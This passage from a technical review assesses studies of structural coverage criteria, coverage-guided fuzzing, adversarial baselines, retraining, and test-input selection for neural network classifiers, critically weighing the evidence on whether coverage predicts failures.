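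The networks were also unusually weak. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020), a study with a similar design, used a LeNet-5 that classified 98.68% of MNIST's test digits correctly. The LeNet-5 in the diversity study made about nine times as many errors, and that study's LeNet-1 misclassified 9,754 of the 60,000 digits in its own training set. Better training would probably remove many of those failures, and the rest might be of a different kind, such as failures on digits that people also find hard to read.

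Weak networks make the statistics easier. A network with 98.68% accuracy gets only about one image wrong in a random hundred, which is too few errors to rank test sets by. But a team about to release a network probably has an accurate one, and it is unclear whether results from weak networks would apply to it.

### Mixing natural and adversarial inputs

Several earlier studies, mostly using adversarial examples, had suggested that coverage does detect faults. Li and colleagues (2019) questioned this evidence in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour into many small regions. Li's team found adversarial examples spread throughout those regions, whereas the available natural inputs were sparse. An attack can therefore find wrong answers almost anywhere, whether or not it raises coverage. Aghababaeyan and colleagues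 report that Li's team found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs.

Chen, Yan and colleagues tested the difference directly on nine pairs of networks and datasets, including ImageNet, steering from road photographs and recognition of spoken words. For each pair they drew 500 test sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs. Some sets contained only natural inputs, while others mixed in a random share of altered ones. They counted every misprediction separately, without grouping failures into faults.

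On the mixed sets, criteria that count neurons or sections of their outputs generally had weak, absent or negative correlations with the share of failures. The likelihood version of surprise coverage did better, with at least a moderate correlation (0.4 or more) on over half of the pairs. On natural inputs alone, its advantage vanished. These are some of its correlations for sets of 1,000:

| Network and data | Natural and altered inputs | Natural inputs only |
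|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| Dave, steering | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.17 | −0.07 |

The altered inputs for the three image classifiers came from the Carlini/Wagner attack (CW), those for Dave from covering parts of the picture, and those for DeepSpeech from an attack on the audio.

The study measured 61 correlations on natural inputs across all seven criteria. Of these, 45 were not significant, three were negative and 13 were positive but weak, at most 0.20. With 500 sets instead of 60, even a correlation of 0.1 is significant, so the study could easily have detected a moderate link.

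Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the small number of natural failures, which left the sets with nearly equal failure rates. This explanation fits MNIST, where a set of 1,000 would contain about 13 failures. It fits ImageNet less well, because VGG-19 got 35% of the test images wrong, yet none of the seven correlations exceeded 0.19.

A more general explanation is that the mixed sets differed far more from one another than the natural sets did. Some contained almost no altered inputs and others contained almost only altered ones, so their failure rates could range from a few per cent to nearly 100%. Among natural ImageNet sets of 1,000 inputs, random sampling would leave most failure rates within three percentage points of the average. A criterion may separate ordinary data from heavily altered data without being able to rank ordinary sets by failure rate.

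Even the good results for surprise coverage depended on its upper limit, which Chen, Yan and colleagues had set at the highest surprise score among the test inputs. When they lowered the limit enough to exclude the top tenth, the correlation with the share of CW inputs on MNIST fell from 0.91 to −0.21. A tester would have no obvious way to choose the limit.

A small experiment in the same paper compared how much natural and adversarial inputs add to coverage. On ResNet-20, 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images gave a KMNC of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 more natural images raised it to 64.50%, while adding 5,000 adversarial images made with CW instead raised it to 63.83%. The natural images thus added slightly more coverage, much as Kim and colleagues would expect.

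*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which presents a tool for comparing criteria, also concludes that many neuron-based measures respond poorly to functional diversity and to a test set's ability to detect defects.

### Variety within a class and across classes

The same team reached a more favourable conclusion in a revised version of its study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020). They used ten pairs and again fixed the size of the test sets, but this time they also counted the classes in each set. They separately examined sets restricted to a tenth of the classes, or a single class for CIFAR-10.

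NC, KMNC, TKNC and importance-driven coverage, which focuses on the neurons that matter most to a network's decisions, rose with the number of classes in a test set. They correlated positively with the share of failures in sets restricted to a few classes, but not in sets that contained every class. Surprise coverage correlated with the share of failures in both kinds of set but had no clear link with the number of classes.

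This pattern makes sense if neuron-based criteria mainly measure how varied a test set is. In a set with all ten classes, most of the variety comes from differences between classes, such as cars and frogs, which have little to do with errors. In a set of only cars, more of it comes from odd angles and unusual car models, which a network is more likely to get wrong. Neuron-based coverage might then be useful for comparing sets of cars even if it is useless for comparing mixed sets.

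Yan and colleagues recommend these criteria for generating new tests from a few classes at a time. Because of this restriction, their findings don't give a tester grounds to trust an overall coverage score for the whole product. The first version found its strong correlations on mixed sets, so it would be unwise to read the positive results as evidence about natural inputs alone.

### Choosing tests from a harder pool

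Another design uses coverage to choose inputs rather than to score randomly drawn sets. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl went through a large pool in random order, kept an input only if it raised coverage, and stopped at 10,000. They counted mispredictions rather than distinct faults, and compared the result with a random selection.

Byun and colleagues also introduced a criterion that does not use the tested network. A second network learns to compress each image into seven numbers, which stand for features such as the style of a digit. The criterion divides each number's range into five or six sections, each holding an equal share of the training data, and measures the fraction of all combinations of sections that a test set reaches. Five sections give 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations. A tester can turn an unreached combination back into a picture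 to see what kind of input is missing. In one demonstration, Byun and colleagues left out the digits 2 and 6 on purpose, and the unreached combinations showed that these digits were missing.

The criterion by Byun and colleagues resembles input distribution coverage, a measure by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa that also counts combinations of learned features. Neither Aghababaeyan's team nor Chen and Yan's included that measure in their correlations. (In the study by Yan and colleagues, IDC stands for importance-driven coverage.) The results for Byun and colleagues' criterion are therefore the closest evidence here on how such measures relate to failures, although the two methods aren't interchangeable.

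Those results depended heavily on the pool. For steering, where the test pictures came from quite different circumstances than the training pictures, the finer version of the new criterion selected sets with failure rates of 40% to 65%, compared with 16% to 17% for random choice. On CIFAR-10, it did about as well as random choice.

On MNIST, choosing inputs by the distance version of surprise coverage found more failures than random choice, with a failure rate of 20.7% against 11.0% on one network. No criterion that only counted neurons or sections did meaningfully better than random choice on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Choosing the inputs the network was least certain about, without using coverage, gave a failure rate of 41.0% on the same MNIST network.

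The pools for MNIST and CIFAR-10 also contained corrupted images, such as ones with noise or altered brightness. Many of these were harder than ordinary test images, although nobody had designed them to fool a particular network. In pools like these, unfamiliar inputs are more likely to cause failures, which favours any criterion that gives unfamiliar inputs higher scores. The link between unfamiliarity and failure may be much weaker in a random sample of clean photographs.

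The size limit didn't fix the size of every test suite, because some criteria, such as NC, ran out of inputs that could raise their score long before 10,000. Byun and colleagues saw that NC found failures quickly at first and then stopped, so it might have looked useful to someone who could run only a few tests but not to someone who needed thousands.

### Testing without labels

All these studies needed to know the correct answers to count failures. Metamorphic testing doesn't need them, because it checks whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs. For instance, a network should classify a photograph of a car the same way after a slight rotation, so two different answers reveal a failure even if nobody has labelled the photograph.

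In *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) studied coverage in metamorphic testing. They found some neuron coverage measures useful in a correlation analysis, but not robust enough in a second analysis of the measures' stability. Their positive result need not contradict the negative ones, because an inconsistent pair of answers is different evidence from a misprediction. A network that calls a car a face both before and after the image is rotated passes the metamorphic check, although both answers are wrong.

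### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which inputs the studies used and what they counted. The table lists these choices for the studies that measured failures against correct labels.

| Study | Test inputs | What they counted | Size of the test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | natural | clusters of similar failures | fixed, 100 to 1,000 |
| Chen, Yan and colleagues | natural, or mixed with altered inputs | share of failures | fixed, 100 to 1,000 |
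| Yan and colleagues | all classes, or a tenth of them | share of failures and number of classes | fixed |
| Byun and colleagues | natural and corrupted, or from a new setting | share of failures | at most 10,000 |

The presence of altered inputs can explain why surprise coverage did well on some of these test sets and badly on others. Size can't, because Chen, Yan and colleagues held it constant in both cases. Criteria that reward unfamiliar behaviour tend to do better the more a pool departs from the training data. On natural inputs alone, coverage was at most weakly linked to failures. Grouping the failures into faults strengthened the link for geometric diversity but did little for coverage.

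Random sampling probably makes coverage look somewhat less useful than it is. Few testers would choose between 60 random samples of the same data, and none of these samples would leave out a whole kind of input, such as every photograph taken at night. Coverage might expose such an omission. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

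Kim and colleagues remark that researchers have hardly evaluated coverage on faults other than adversarial examples. This is too strong if any misprediction counts as a fault, because the teams led by Li, Chen, Aghababaeyan and Byun had all studied mispredictions on inputs that no attack had altered. However, only Aghababaeyan's team among these tried to count the underlying causes, using clusters to approximate them, so the remark is nearly right if a fault means a cause. It also holds for NLC, the criterion at the centre of the dispute, which Aghababaeyan's, Chen's and Byun's teams did not test.

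## Coverage as a guide for making tests and retraining models

Testers can make more images by altering existing ones, and use coverage to decide which of the new images to keep. This is called coverage-guided fuzzing, after fuzzing, the older practice of feeding a program random or damaged inputs to see whether it breaks. *DeepHunter* (2018), by Xie, Ma and colleagues, introduced a fuzzer for neural networks that several later studies reused.

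### The fuzzing loop

Yuan and colleagues used a loop with five steps:

1. The program picks an image at random from a pool, which at first holds 1,000 test images.
2. It alters the image in a randomly chosen way, for example by changing the contrast, rotating it or blurring it.
3. It checks that the new image is valid. Either fewer than 20% of the pixels must have changed, or no pixel may have changed by as much as 40% of the full brightness range.
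4. It checks whether the new image raises coverage.
5. If the image passes both checks, the program adds it to the pool with the original's label. Otherwise it tries another alteration of the same image, up to 50 times in all.

The run ends after 10,000 rounds or six hours. The loop never checks whether the network's answers are right. The tester does that afterwards, by counting how many of the kept images the network gets wrong.

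A coverage criterion could be bad for scoring finished test sets, where higher coverage should go with more faults, yet good for fuzzing, where a search for higher coverage should lead to faults. A fuzzer uses the criterion only to check whether each alteration raised coverage, and it never compares two unrelated test sets, because its pool only grows. But an image can raise coverage without causing a failure, and any program that alters thousands of images will cause some failures by luck. The natural comparison is therefore with a run that makes the same alterations and ignores coverage.

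### Adding neuron coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues pursued coverage in a different way. They took the PGD and CW attacks and gave each an additional goal. Their version of CW looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that minimises

$$\alpha\,L(h(x+\delta),y)+\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty+\lambda\sum_{l}D\big(out_l(x+\delta),U\big).$$

The first term falls as the network $h$ moves away from the correct answer $y$, and the second is the largest change to any pixel. The third term, which is new, measures how unevenly each layer's activation is spread over its neurons, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This unevenness, $D$, is 0.45 if one of four neurons accounts for 70% of a layer's activation and the others for 10% each, and zero if all four are equally active. Evening out the activation tends to push less active neurons over the threshold, which raises neuron coverage (NC).

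Harel-Canada and colleagues made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, using eight networks and values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 100,000. They correlated neuron coverage (NC) with the share of images on which the attack succeeded, for 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. Only two correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or more), while 33 were negative. Most were weak, and five of the eight on ResNet56 were between 0.52 and 0.59, so the paper's conclusion that higher NC leads to fewer defects is too strong.

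The design also makes a negative result likely, because adding almost any second goal would make an attack less successful at its first. The average success rate was 65% with $\lambda$ at zero and 35% with $\lambda$ at 100,000. The experiment shows that pursuing NC makes an existing attack less successful, but it can't show whether pursuing NC is better than altering images at random.

The results on naturalness are clearer. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of the altered images with those of the originals and is lower for more natural images. Averaged over the networks, FID rose with NC for both attacks and at all four thresholds. One test set had an NC of 29% and an FID of 0.10. Another, with an NC of 33%, had an FID of 2.96 and visibly noisier images.

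They also checked whether the network's answers stayed balanced across the classes. In one experiment, they altered 300 handwritten digits, 30 of each, to raise NC by about 40%. The network then answered "8" for 45% of the images. An 8 tends to activate more of this network's neurons than other digits do, so making every digit look more like an 8 is an easy way to raise NC. The reported balance score of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't be right, because the score would be 0.30 even if the other 55% of answers were all the same digit. Over all 64 combinations, however, the correlation between NC and balance was usually weak, and more often positive than negative.

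Part of the skew probably comes from the added term. The formula pushes each image separately towards activating all the neurons, although NC doesn't require that, and this makes the images more alike. A fuzzing loop counts a neuron only the first time an image activates it, so a second image that activates the same neurons doesn't increase coverage.

### Fuzzing with and without coverage

Yuan and colleagues ran their loop on ResNet with different criteria as the guide. TKNP in the table is the criterion that counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons.

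| Guide | CIFAR-10: failures / images kept | Rate | ImageNet: failures / images kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 47% | 6,448 / 10,000 | 64% |
| NC | 1,063 / 1,817 | 59% | 3,309 / 4,157 | 80% |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | 8 / 10 | 80% | 5 / 6 | 83% |
| TKNP | 5,983 / 9,380 | 64% | 7,190 / 10,000 | 72% |
| Neural Coverage (NLC) | 8,716 / 10,000 | 87% | 9,975 / 10,000 | 99.8% |

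NLC produced the most failures on both datasets. NC produced far fewer than random alteration, but only because the program found few images that raised NC. The images it kept failed more often than the randomly altered ones, so a tester with time to check only 1,000 images would have found more failures with NC than with random alteration.

Unlike the guided runs, the random run skipped both the validity check and the coverage check, so it kept every alteration, however destructive. It also kept its first attempt in each round, whereas the guided runs could make up to 50 attempts. The 10,000 images kept under NLC could therefore be a selection from as many as 500,000, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how many alterations the program tried.

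The TKNP run on ImageNet helps to separate these effects. Almost every ImageNet picture forms a new pattern (in an earlier comparison, 50,000 noisy copies of 100 images formed 50,000 patterns), so a fuzzer guided by TKNP keeps nearly any valid alteration. This is in effect a random run with the validity check on. Its failure rate was 72%, so the check did not keep failures low. NLC's rate was much higher, at 99.8%, so its guidance evidently contributed a great deal to the number of failures.

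NLC contributed little to the naturalness of the images. On ImageNet, FID was 131.9 for the random run, 101.1 for TKNP and 98.9 for NLC. Nearly all of the improvement over the random run also appeared with TKNP, so it is more likely due to the validity check than to NLC, which Yuan and colleagues credit with producing natural images.

The program kept no images on either dataset when guided by *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC). This result is hard to believe because noise alone had raised KMNC on the same kind of network, so a fuzzer should have found at least a few acceptable images.

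Kim and colleagues accept this kind of evaluation, and it supports using NLC as a guide more strongly than the comparisons of finished test sets support using it as a score. NLC's preference for extreme outputs is a drawback when measuring completeness but may be useful when searching for errors. Uncertainty worked better than coverage when Byun and colleagues chose digits from a pool, so it would help to add a baseline in which the program makes 50 alterations and keeps the one that leaves the network least certain.

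Yuan and colleagues call these failures "faults", but they didn't group them by cause. They counted the classes the network wrongly predicted, which were 732 of ImageNet's 1,000 under NLC and 595 in the random run. More failures usually include more classes, but NC reached 672 classes with about half as many failures as the random run, so the number of failures can't fully explain the difference. By this rough measure, guided fuzzing seems to produce more varied errors.

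### Searching for failures directly

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter, a fuzzer, with PGD, a gradient-based attack, and found that PGD was better at uncovering failures. (This is a different team from the Yan and colleagues who counted classes in random test sets.) Each step of PGD is meant to push the network towards a wrong answer, while DeepHunter searches without regard to whether the network is right.

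Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison and added satellite images, a larger network and FGSM, an attack that needs less computation because it changes the image in a single step. The attacks again caused significantly more failures than DeepHunter (p < 0.001). They also made two restricted versions of DeepHunter. One could only change pixel values, for example by adding noise or adjusting brightness, and the other could only make changes such as rotation and blurring. Their failure rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.45).

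*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* found that adversarial examples were widespread, so it isn't surprising that the attacks won. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because DeepHunter and PGD also alter images differently. For example, PGD can't rotate a picture, and developers who expect crooked cameras may care more about rotation than about attackers. Neither team compared DeepHunter with a version of itself that ignored coverage.

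*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) introduced BayesWarp, a more recent method that also searches for failures directly. BayesWarp finds the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer and alters only those. A statistical model fitted to the alterations tried so far predicts which new ones will weaken the original answer or strengthen a competing one. BayesWarp favours alterations with a good predicted effect, but also ones whose effect is still uncertain, so that it doesn't keep finding the same kind of error.

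Duan and colleagues compared BayesWarp with three tools guided by neuron activity, giving each 10,000 alterations per starting image. The best version of BayesWarp found more failures than those tools on all six networks, with lower neuron coverage (NC) every time. On VGG16 with CIFAR-10, for example, it found about 4,750 failures with an NC of 54.6%, while NSGen, one of the three tools, found about 4,120 with an NC of 69.4%. But BayesWarp had higher top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC) than NSGen, 36.1% compared with 21.6%, so whether more failures went with more coverage depended on the criterion.

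One part of the study needs repeating before anyone relies on it. When Duan and colleagues replaced the statistical model with random choices, the number of failures on each of the six networks fell to 5% of the original figure, to the printed decimal place. Independent measurements would rarely agree so closely.

### Altered images that no longer show the same thing

In their experiments, Duan and colleagues count any change from the network's original answer as a failure. The network had classified all the starting images correctly, so a new answer is wrong only if the altered image still shows the same thing. If the alterations turn a 3 into an 8, "8" is the correct answer, but it would count as a failure. The same problem arises in any fuzzer that gives an altered image the original's label.

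Duan and colleagues checked their failures with CLIP, a separate network that turns each image into a list of numbers reflecting its content. They scored how similar each altered image was to its original, on a scale where 1 means the same content.

| Tool | Similarity 0.8 or more | 0.6 to 0.8 | Below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 32.4% | 41.7% | 25.9% |
| SUNTest | 38.1% | 36.4% | 25.5% |
| NSGen | 57.7% | 24.7% | 17.6% |
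| BayesWarp | 71.3% | 21.4% | 7.3% |

Between 7% and 26% of the reported failures thus bore little resemblance to the original. These figures only approximate the rates of invalid images, because people might still recognise some low-scoring images, and a 3 that has become an 8 might score high. Still, they suggest that a raw failure count can overstate the performance of some tools more than others.

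Suppose that a share $i$ of the generated images is invalid, and that the network "fails" on a share $f$ of the valid images and a share $g$ of the invalid ones. Then

$$\text{reported failure rate}=(1-i)f+ig.$$

With ten equally common classes, any answer the network gives for an unrecognisable image will match the inherited label about one time in ten, so $g$ is about 0.9. If 20% of the images are unrecognisable and the network gets 40% of the valid ones wrong, the reported rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 50%. More than a third of the reported failures would then be meaningless. A tool can also raise its score by damaging more images.

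A simple validity check can't prevent this. The rule that Yuan and colleagues used lets a fuzzer change fewer than 20% of the pixels in any way. In a CIFAR-10 image, which measures 32 by 32 pixels, that is enough to black out a 14-by-14 square in the middle, where the object usually is. The rule also allows changes to every pixel, with a limit of 102 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The fuzzer could therefore turn a photograph with values from 60 to 240 into a uniform grey of 150, since no pixel would change by more than 90.

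Changes can also accumulate, because the published version of the loop compares each new image with the pool image it came from, which may itself be an altered copy. If the program picks evenly from the pool and keeps 10,000 images, the average kept image is about 2.6 alterations away from a real photograph. Each alteration might pass the check even though the final image would fail if compared with the original photograph.

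Harel-Canada and colleagues found extreme cases when they ran DeepXplore and DeepTest, two earlier tools that use NC as a guide. Many of the road scenes came out completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels. These images show no road, so a wrong angle on them is not evidence of how well the network drives. FID can miss such cases when they are few because it describes a whole set of images, so someone has to look at a sample of the failures.

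The choice of criterion can make the problem worse. *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 11 criteria on six image datasets and nine networks, using natural images rather than generated ones. It found that surprise measures, NBC and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) could help to pick out images that the network gets wrong, but they also picked out images unlike anything in the network's training data.

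This result is more favourable than those of the correlation studies, probably because ranking single images is easier than ranking random sets, in which the differences between images largely average out. Such a ranking helps a team decide which of its collected photographs to label. In a fuzzer, though, a criterion that favours unfamiliar images needs a stricter validity check, because it will also favour alterations that ruin the picture.

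### Retraining on the generated tests

Developers usually try to repair a network by adding the failing images, correctly labeled, to its training data and retraining it. If high-coverage tests are better tests, one might expect retraining with them to produce a better network, and in particular a more robust one, meaning its answers stay the same when the input changes slightly.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined whether coverage correlates with robustness in 100 networks. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and made the other 75 by retraining each of these separately on adversarial examples from three attacks. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a change to an image must be before the network's answer can change.

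They first ran the same test images through all the networks trained on each dataset. NC had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29. This correlation is across networks rather than test sets, so a tester can't use it to judge whether raising coverage is worthwhile.

In their second, more relevant comparison, they measured how much the adversarial examples added to coverage and how much robustness changed after retraining. No criterion showed a positive correlation, and TKNC showed a negative one on CIFAR-10. With only 42 pairs of networks for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10, though, correlations weaker than about 0.2 would not have been significant. The adversarial examples also came from attacks, not from a search for coverage. Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining may differ too much from fixing code for the analogy to hold. A programmer can correct one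 line without changing the rest, but retraining may change the whole network.

Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They used DeepHunter to generate images that the network got wrong, then retrained it on either the images that raised coverage or those that didn't. Both groups consisted of failures, so any difference should come from coverage. They found no significant difference on any of 11 measures related to robustness. The p-values ranged from 0.08 to 0.49, so the experiment may have missed a small benefit, but it gives developers no reason to prefer the failures that raise coverage.

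Retraining also significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary images in Yang and colleagues' experiments, whether the added images came from DeepHunter or from attacks. Duan and colleagues report the opposite for BayesWarp, with higher accuracy on ordinary test images after further training on 1,000 failures. Some of that gain may come from training for longer, since they compared the result with the network before the extra training.

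Yang and colleagues also found that retraining against gradient-based attacks did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell (p = 0.024). Restricting DeepHunter to changes in pixel values didn't make its failures easier to repair, so its ability to rotate and blur images doesn't fully explain the result. DeepHunter found fewer failures than the attacks, but some of its failures apparently had causes that the attacks did not expose. A team that used only the method with the highest failure count would miss those faults.

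## What nominal, boundary, corner and adversarial inputs each reveal

Kim and colleagues recommend that a test set contain nominal, boundary, corner and adversarial inputs, but they did not compare the four kinds in an experiment. The evidence comes from studies that each examined one or two kinds, usually to find out how to choose inputs when labels are expensive.

### Nominal inputs

Testers can get nominal inputs by recording the inputs a product receives in service, drawing a random sample and labelling it. Software engineers call this operational testing. Only nominal inputs have a failure rate that directly estimates the one in service. If the network fails on a share $\theta$ of inputs in service and the tester labels $n$ random ones, the observed share of failures will typically differ from $\theta$ by about $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$.

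However, a random sample of inputs to an accurate network contains few failures to learn from. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested a network that read 99.05% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. A random sample of 200 digits contained 1.9 failures on average. A sample of 50 has a 62% chance of containing none. In one set of 30 small samples, 18 contained no failures, and a tester who drew any of those 18 would have concluded that the network was perfect.

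DeepEST picks inputs that look likely to fail, then corrects for that bias. It measures risk by the network's confidence or by how far an input lies from the training data. Once it has picked a risky-looking input, it chooses most later inputs with probabilities that rise with their risk, and about a fifth at random in case the risk score is misleading.

The correction gives less weight to inputs that were more likely to be picked. In its simplest form, for a pool of $N$ inputs,

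$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th picked input fails and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance of picking that input on any one draw. If every input has the same chance, $1/N$, the formula gives the plain share of failures.

Suppose a network is unsure about 1,000 photographs in a pool and gets 40% of them wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 0.5% of them wrong, so the true failure rate for the pool is 4.45%. A tester labels 150 photographs from the unsure group and 50 from the confident group, and finds about 60 failures, a raw rate of 30%. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the pool gives an estimate that averages 4.45%. A plain random sample of 200 would have contained only about nine failures.

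The estimate is most vulnerable to error in the confident group. In 78% of such samples, the 50 photographs from this group include no failures, so the estimate is about 4.0%. A single failure among them raises it to 5.8%.

Guerriero and his co-authors compared DeepEST with random sampling on five networks, labelling 200 inputs each time. These are the average numbers of failures found when confidence was the measure of risk:

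| Network and data | Accuracy | Random sampling | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.05% | 1.9 | 44.6 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.68% | 2.8 | 65.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.59% | 12.6 | 85.0 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.66% | 37.9 | 106.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.48% | 57.3 | 131.2 |

DeepEST helped most on accurate networks, where it found up to 23 times as many failures as random sampling. On the least accurate network, it found about twice as many.

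In 2021 the team reported that DeepEST estimated accuracy about as precisely as existing methods. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), the team's later comparison of eight sampling methods, found that DeepEST's estimates were often significantly worse than those of random sampling, although DeepEST still exposed many more failures (80.5 against 14.6 on MNIST). A simpler method, which picks each input with probability proportional to the network's lack of confidence, found 69.8 failures on MNIST and estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling did. On CIFAR-100, though, random sampling gave better estimates than this method too.

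A new product has no service data to sample, so Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes drawing test cases from a model instead. The model is a structured catalogue of the things and conditions a system may meet, with a probability for each combination. Wiesbrock demonstrates it on automatic train operation. Any estimate based on these test cases depends on whether the probabilities are right.

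Even a perfect random sample describes only the period it came from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, tested a network that detects malicious Android apps. It correctly classified 99.2% of apps from 2017, but only 96.3% of a set in which half the apps dated from 2018. If it did equally well on the older half, it misclassified about 6.6% of the newer apps, more than eight times its failure rate on the 2017 apps.

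### Easy questions that still cause failures

Inputs that are ordinary and easy for people can still cause failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

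The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models did so for 86% of the families on average. If 3% of answers were wrong and the errors were independent, 16 correct answers in a row would occur only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

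In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions produced 11 in total. Among the 12 best models, most families that had failures had them on only one of the four questions. A tester who tried only one question from such a family would have a three in four chance of missing the problem. An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture, so repeating a test is pointless, but close variants could expose faults that a single picture misses.

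Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they filtered the variants in a similar way. They also required at least three of four people to answer the original correctly. The questions are therefore not a random sample of easy ones, and models probably fail less often on everyday easy questions. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so they were not used for the filtering, but they may well share weaknesses with older models.

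People are also poor judges of which inputs a model will get right. Across 19 categories of question, human accuracy and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which the models often got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. A developer who picks "ordinary" test inputs by intuition could easily leave out inputs that the model gets wrong.

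### Boundary inputs

Looking for inputs with uncertain predictions takes less computation than any other way of finding boundary inputs. A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) describes several measures based on these probabilities. Confidence is the largest probability, and margin is the gap between the two largest. DeepGini is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so it rises as the probabilities become more even.

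The measures can disagree when there are more than two classes:

| Probabilities of three classes | Confidence | Margin | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.545 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The two inputs have the same confidence. The first is closer to a boundary by margin, because its top two classes nearly tie, but the second is more uncertain by DeepGini. With only two classes, all three measures rank inputs in the same order.

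Other methods create boundary inputs. DeepJanus, a tool by Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella, searches for pairs of very similar inputs where the network handles one correctly and the other incorrectly. Bisection is a simpler method. A tester takes a picture that the network calls a car and one that it calls a face, blends them half and half, and checks how the network classifies the blend. The boundary must lie between the blend and whichever original got the other answer, so the tester blends those two next. Ten rounds narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. The result may be a mixture of a car and a face that no camera would record.

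Kao and colleagues include a boundary coverage measure in ADEPT. It uses bisection for pairs of classes and assesses how well the test inputs cover the boundaries between them. A classifier with ten classes has 45 such pairs. A test set could contain many uncertain images and still leave most pairs untested if the uncertainty was nearly always between cat and dog.

Boundary inputs are especially useful for detecting changes after retraining, as Kim and colleagues pointed out. Suppose retraining changes a network's answers to 100 of 10,000 stored images, and 80 of those are among the 1,000 with the smallest margins. A random sample of 200 images would contain about two changed answers, while 200 drawn at random from the small-margin group would contain about 16. Some changes may be improvements, so the tester still needs labels to tell which are errors. If running the network takes little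 compute, the tester could instead run both versions on all 10,000 images and label only the 100 on which they disagree.

Testing guided by a network's confidence mainly misses the errors that the network makes confidently. In the 2021 experiments by Guerriero and colleagues, DeepEST guided by confidence found nearly half of the failures on MNIST with 200 labels. On the more accurate of the two networks, it then stalled because the remaining failures were digits that the network misread with high confidence. With 400 or 800 labels, a version guided by distance from the training data found more failures. On CIFAR-100, the network was often wrong even when it was highly confident.

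Asgari and colleagues tested such methods outside image recognition, on 17 models that classify program code, for example by whether it contains a security vulnerability. Uncertainty again helped find failures early, but measures of how unusual an input is were more reliable for estimating accuracy. The results varied a good deal between tasks and models, so a team would have to check them on its own data.

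### Corner cases

Random sampling finds rare conditions slowly. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a snow-covered road, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and finding 50 would take about 50,000 photographs. Testers therefore have to look for corner cases deliberately.

One source is failures that users have already noticed. Kelly and colleagues collected popular social media posts that showed models failing at simple tasks, and used them to decide which abilities to test. Such collections contain real problems, but only those that somebody spotted and found worth sharing. They also don't show how common the problems are.

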